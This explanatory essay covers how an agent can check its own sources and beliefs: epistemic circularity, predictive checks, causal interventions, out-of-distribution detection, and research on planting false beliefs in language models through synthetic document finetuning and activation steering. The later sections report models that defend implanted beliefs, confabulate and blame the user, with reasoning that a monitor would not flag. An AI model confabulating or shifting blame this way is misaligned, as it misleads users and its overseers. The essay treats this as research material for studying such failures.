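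Stewart Cohen argued that any theory that lets us learn from a source before we know it is reliable makes it too easy to know that it is reliable. A theory could avoid this by requiring us to know first that the source is reliable, but we usually find that out by comparing it with another source, whose reliability we would also have to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that we would eventually run out of new sources and have to go back to one we had already used.

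William Alston thought this circle was unavoidable for basic sources such as perception and memory. To check whether you saw a cup correctly, you have to look again or touch it, which also relies on perception. Alston still held that such a check can justify trusting perception if perception is in fact reliable. But he noticed that a crystal-ball gazer could say the same about crystal balls, so the argument doesn't show which sources deserve trust. Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that he was right to be uneasy about this.

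### Ways out of the circle

Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to trust our basic sources of information by default, since no inquiry could begin otherwise. Critics reply that this shows that trusting them is practical but gives no reason to think they are reliable. Default trust is a sensible starting policy for an agent, but it won't help the agent detect a faulty sensor.

The philosopher Barnett thinks Roxanne made her mistake earlier, when she concluded from the gauge that the tank was full, because she should not use a questionable source on any matter. This seems right for an instrument she knows nothing about, but an agent that followed this rule for every source could never learn anything.

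An agent can sometimes detect a source's faults using only that source. Alvin Goldman considered the case where vision is randomly unreliable, which would produce many inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, if Roxanne looked at the gauge five times in a minute and got five different readings, she would know something was wrong. But if the gauge always showed twice the true amount, she would get the same wrong reading each time.

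She can do better with a second instrument. Suppose she fills up at a pump that measures fuel, and compares the pump with the gauge. Each has an 80% chance of working, a faulty one shows one of ten levels at random, and the faults are independent. Before the comparison, the chance that both work is 64%. Two working instruments always agree, and any other pair agrees a tenth of the time, so if they agree, the chance that both work is

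0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

Roxanne didn't need to know beforehand that either instrument was reliable, but she did need to assume that their faults were independent. If the same garage had set both to the wrong scale, they would agree and both be wrong.

She can also make a prediction that could fail, for example that the gauge will drop from full to half after 300 kilometres. This test would catch a stuck gauge, but not one that estimated the fuel from the distance driven, which would never show a leak.

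### Predictive checks

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a general method statisticians use to test a model's predictions. They fit the model to the data, use it to simulate many new data sets of the same size, and compare some feature of the real data with the same feature in the simulations. If the simulations almost never produce the value found in the real data, something is wrong with the model.

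Imagine a delivery robot whose model treats a door as open half the time, independently on each visit. In 20 visits, the robot finds the door open ten times in a row and then closed ten times in a row. The number of open visits is exactly what the model predicts. But the door had 19 chances to differ from the visit before, so the model predicts 9.5 changes on average, and the robot saw only one. Of the 2^19 equally likely patterns of changes, one has no changes and 19 have a single change, so the probability of seeing at most one is

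(1 + 19) / 2^19 ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000.

The robot might never discover this problem by using Bayes' rule. If it considers only models in which visits are independent, and is unsure only how often the door is open, these 20 visits make it more confident that the figure is near 50%. A model in which the door changes between visits 10% of the time makes the same sequence about 7,900 times as probable as the independent model with a figure of 50% does. But if the robot initially gave the changing-door model zero probability, updating can't raise it. As Gelman and Shalizi put it, the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known". Adding "none of the above" as a hypothesis doesn't solve this, because the robot would have to specify how probable each sequence of open and closed doors is when all its other models are wrong.

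Gelman and Shalizi describe the same thing in research on American elections, where the first model assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of its predictions beside survey data showed this was wrong. The difference in how rich and poor people voted was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers expanded the model, then had to expand it again after the 2008 election.

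Passing a check is strong evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a check a severe test. Counting how often the door was open is not a severe test for patterns over time, and even counting changes can miss a pattern. If the door alternated between two visits open and two visits closed, the robot would find it open on ten of 20 visits and see nine changes, so the independent model would pass both checks. The model would fail if the robot compared each visit with the one two visits earlier, because all 18 comparisons would differ, which has a probability of 1 in 262,144 under the model.

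A robot that runs enough checks will also find faults that aren't there. If a correct model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Choosing a check after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely, because nearly every sequence has some odd feature. The robot can guard against this by testing a suspected pattern on its next 20 visits.

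Gelman and Shalizi point out that enough data would expose some error in almost any model, so they look for errors that would spoil a particular conclusion. The pattern in when the door is open might not matter to a robot that only needs to estimate how often it will be open over a year. But it matters to a robot that just found the door closed and is deciding whether to go back, because the independent model gives a 50% chance that the door will be open next time, while the model with occasional changes gives 10%.

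### Why watching is not enough

A model can pass every check against what the agent observes and still be wrong about what the agent's actions will do. For example, a lamp may always be on when a switch is up and off when it is down. The switch may control the lamp, or a timer may control both, moving the switch with a motor and turning the lamp on and off through a separate circuit. Someone who only watched would see the same thing in both cases, so watching longer would not help them decide between the two.

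Flipping the switch would. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(switch up) for setting the switch by hand, as opposed to finding it up. If the timer keeps the lamp on half the time, the probabilities are:

| | Switch controls the lamp | Timer sets both |
|---|---|---|
| P(lamp on, given switch up) | 1 | 1 |
| P(lamp on, given do(switch up)) | 1 | ½ |

The agent has to flip the switch at times that don't depend on the timer. If it always turns the switch on at six in the evening, just as the timer turns on the lamp, it will see a perfect match whether or not the switch affects the lamp.

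*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three layers of facts: what we would see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. The paper proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every set of causal mechanisms, the facts at one layer do not determine all the facts at the next. "Almost every" means that if we drew the mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

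Their proof of the step from seeing to doing uses something much like the timer. For any system whose variables are statistically related, they construct another in which a single hidden cause sets all the variables. The two systems produce the same observations but respond differently to interventions.

An invented medical example in the same work shows how much observations can mislead. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks good because doctors give it mainly to the patients it helps.

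Experiments also can't always show what caused a particular outcome. In one imaginary world, a treatment has no effect, and half of all patients survive with or without it. In another, the treatment saves the half who would have died without it and kills the half who would have survived. An experiment in either world would find 50% survival in both the treated and untreated groups, so it couldn't show whether the treatment caused a particular patient's death. An agent can face the same difficulty when it wants to know whether its own action caused a particular failure.

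An agent can still learn causes by watching, but the theorem means it has to add assumptions. If the agent knows that nothing except people's choices moves the switch, and that those choices have no other connection with the lamp, it can infer from watching that the switch controls the lamp. Bareinboim and colleagues work out which assumptions are enough in many such cases. The agent can't tell from observation alone whether those assumptions are true.

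### Noticing that the world has changed since training

Even an accurate model can go out of date. Researchers call inputs unlike those in training "out-of-distribution". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that coping with such inputs and detecting them are different problems that need different methods. For example, a robot might walk well on ice without detecting that ice is new to it, or it might detect this and still fall.

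One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a model to assign probabilities to inputs, then flag the improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that this can fail. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. The models seemed to have learned low-level statistics of the pictures rather than what was in them.

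A simple model shows how this can happen. Let each input be a list of 1,000 numbers, and let each number in the training data follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the model's probability density for an input is

−½ × (sum of the squares of the numbers)

For training inputs, the squares add up to about 1,000, so the result is about −500. For new inputs whose numbers are half as spread out, the squares add up to about 250, so the result is about −125. The model therefore assigns the new inputs a higher probability than the training inputs, by 375 nats, or a factor of about 10^163.

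*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes raising an alarm when an input's probability is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. In the example, training inputs score around −500, with a standard deviation of about 22, so −125 would be an obvious anomaly. But a list of a thousand 1s would score exactly −500 and pass, even though the training data would never contain it. Another remedy, which Theis cites, is to compare an input's probability with its compressed file size (*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, 2019).

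No detector can work in every situation, however. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings a method that learns from familiar examples can't get close to the best possible detector. For example, a sensor's familiar readings might be spread evenly between 0 and 10. In one building, unfamiliar readings are as common as familiar ones and are spread evenly between 9 and 11. A reading of 9.5 is then five times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, so the best detector would raise an alarm. In another building, unfamiliar readings lie between 10 and 12, so the best detector would accept 9.5. A detector that has seen only familiar readings has the same data in both buildings, so it can't make the best choice in both.

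Fang adds that the conditions for these theorems may not hold in practice, and identifies cases in which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection becomes learnable in several cases where it had been ruled out, if the number of examples a method needs can depend on the situation. This doesn't help with the two buildings, because no number of familiar readings would show which building the sensor was in.

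It is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model. Training data cover so much of the web that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). *AP-OOD* (2026) adds that developers often keep the data secret and train their models in several phases, so "the training data" could mean several things. It also cautions that a detector's success on particular data sets may not show how well it would do on the many untested kinds of unfamiliar input.

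The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids part of the problem by comparing the probabilities a language model gives to a text before and after further training on a narrow subject. A short greeting is probable both before and after, but a question about overdrafts should be more probable after training on banking conversations. The comparison helps a banking assistant detect requests outside its subject, but it does not show whether the facts the assistant learned about banking are still true.

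An agent can also notice a change and misread it, as Gemini 3 did when it refused to accept the current date. An accurate detector would have shown only that the date was unfamiliar.

### Robots trained in many simulators

Developers who train robots in simulation often want them to work the same way in the real world. One method, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's lighting, colours, friction and weights so widely that reality resembles one more variant. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

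Varying the friction in a simulator can make it harder for a robot to detect the move to a real floor. Suppose the simulated floor always has a friction value of 0.5, and the robot's measurements have a standard error of 0.05. If the robot measures 0.7 on a real floor, that is four standard errors from 0.5. In the simulator, a measurement at least that far from 0.5 would occur only about 6 times in 100,000. If the developers had instead varied friction around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one measurement in three would be that far away, and 0.7 would not be unusual.

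By taking more measurements, the robot could estimate this floor's friction more precisely, but it couldn't tell whether the floor was real. It could still notice something that no variant contained, such as a floor that bends. If it had past readings from real floors, it could also compare new readings with them. The real readings would probably vary much less than the simulated ones, so a sudden change would stand out.

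A robot that doesn't notice the change may still walk well without knowing that it can now injure someone. Developers who use this method therefore need another way to make sure the robot treats people as real, such as training it to avoid hitting them in every simulator.

### False beliefs from synthetic documents

Developers can also change what a language model believes about the world. In synthetic document finetuning, they write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train the model on them. Researchers use this method partly to see how a model behaves when it holds a particular belief, such as that it is not being tested.

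Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one test of these beliefs, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate. Most of the false beliefs survived both tests, and in the debate the model often defended them by citing details from the invented documents.

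Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues let a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, use up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason, and prompted it to consider possible contradictions and the reliability of its knowledge. The amount of reasoning had almost no effect on six planted beliefs. One response mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

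Planted beliefs that contradicted basic science were weaker. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used the law in physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A model could test such a claim against other things it knows. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the year of a planet in a circular orbit would increase with the square of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so its year would last 5.2², or about 27, Earth years. The model has probably also learned that Jupiter's year lasts about 12 Earth years.

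The cake claim has fewer consequences, and the invented documents can cover most of them. The beliefs then support one another even if they are wrong, just as readings from the gauge that always shows double agree with one another. An agent with an oven could still test the claim by baking two cakes.

Outside researchers can look for traces of planted falsehoods in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible false events dated before then. To build the probes, the researchers needed to know which statements were true, information the model itself would not have. The probes may also have relied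 partly on the style of the invented documents, so the results do not show that the model internally represented the claims as false.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to make a model believe false claims without a new training run for each one. They trained small models on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put new false claims in the same place. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B treated the new claims as its own knowledge in 9% of answers. After training on 10,000 claims, it did so in 86%, but it gave up its new beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on one claim at a time.

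Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" among those that a model's activations were making it more likely to say. These words appeared when the original model read a false claim in the prompt, but hardly at all in the trained model. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally representing the claim as false. They do not claim that their method can give a model real beliefs about its own situation, because they tested those beliefs only by measuring whether the model's behaviour changed. They also expect that more capable models may be better at noticing when a planted claim conflicts with what they know.

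The term "belief" applies only loosely to language models, which *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, report that models often recalled a planted claim when asked but did not use it in later tasks. An agent could state one belief and act on a different one, so checking what it says about a claim is not enough.

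Planting claims in a model through training can leave traces. The name "Sarah Chen" once appeared 439,000 times in Højmark and Scheurer's synthetic documents. Anyone searching the documents would notice this, but a model normally can't search its own training data. Some of their models also scored lower on standard tests or ended answers in gibberish. An agent that noticed such symptoms in itself would have reason to suspect that someone had altered it, but not to suspect any particular belief.

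A model's false belief can persist even when its context contains the evidence against it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that changed models' activations so that the models misidentified what the user had asked for, such as a sonnet instead of a haiku. The real request was still in the conversation. When contradicted, the models defended the false version and blamed the user for a mistake. Their reasoning fitted the false belief and showed no obvious sign of tampering, so a monitor reading it would see nothing wrong.

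### Combining observation, action and outside help

Suppose an agent wants to know how reliable a database's "restore" command is before it deletes anything. It could start by checking the logs. If engineers have run the command 200 times without a failure, a failure rate above 1.5% is unlikely, because at 1.5% the chance of 200 successes in a row is about 5%. But the logs cover only the cases where engineers chose to run the command, which may have been mostly on small, recent backups.

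The agent could instead create test records of various sizes, delete them and restore them. By the same standard, 20 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. This estimate is much rougher, but it comes from testing the action the agent is considering. For a question that doesn't involve its own actions, such as how many customers will log in tomorrow, the logs may be enough.

Neither method would reveal a fault that also removes the evidence of it. If the agent can read restored records only through the service that restores them, the service could show the agent a complete record when the one on disk is damaged. Somebody with separate access to the disk would have to compare the two. The agent also needs outside help to find out which documents its developers used in training, or whether they changed its activations.

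Consulting more copies of the same model helps only with some errors, because the copies share whatever they learned in training. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of its tool results as real. But if a developer had trained the model to say that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the copies would probably all give that temperature. A model from another developer would be a better check, unless it had learned from the same documents.
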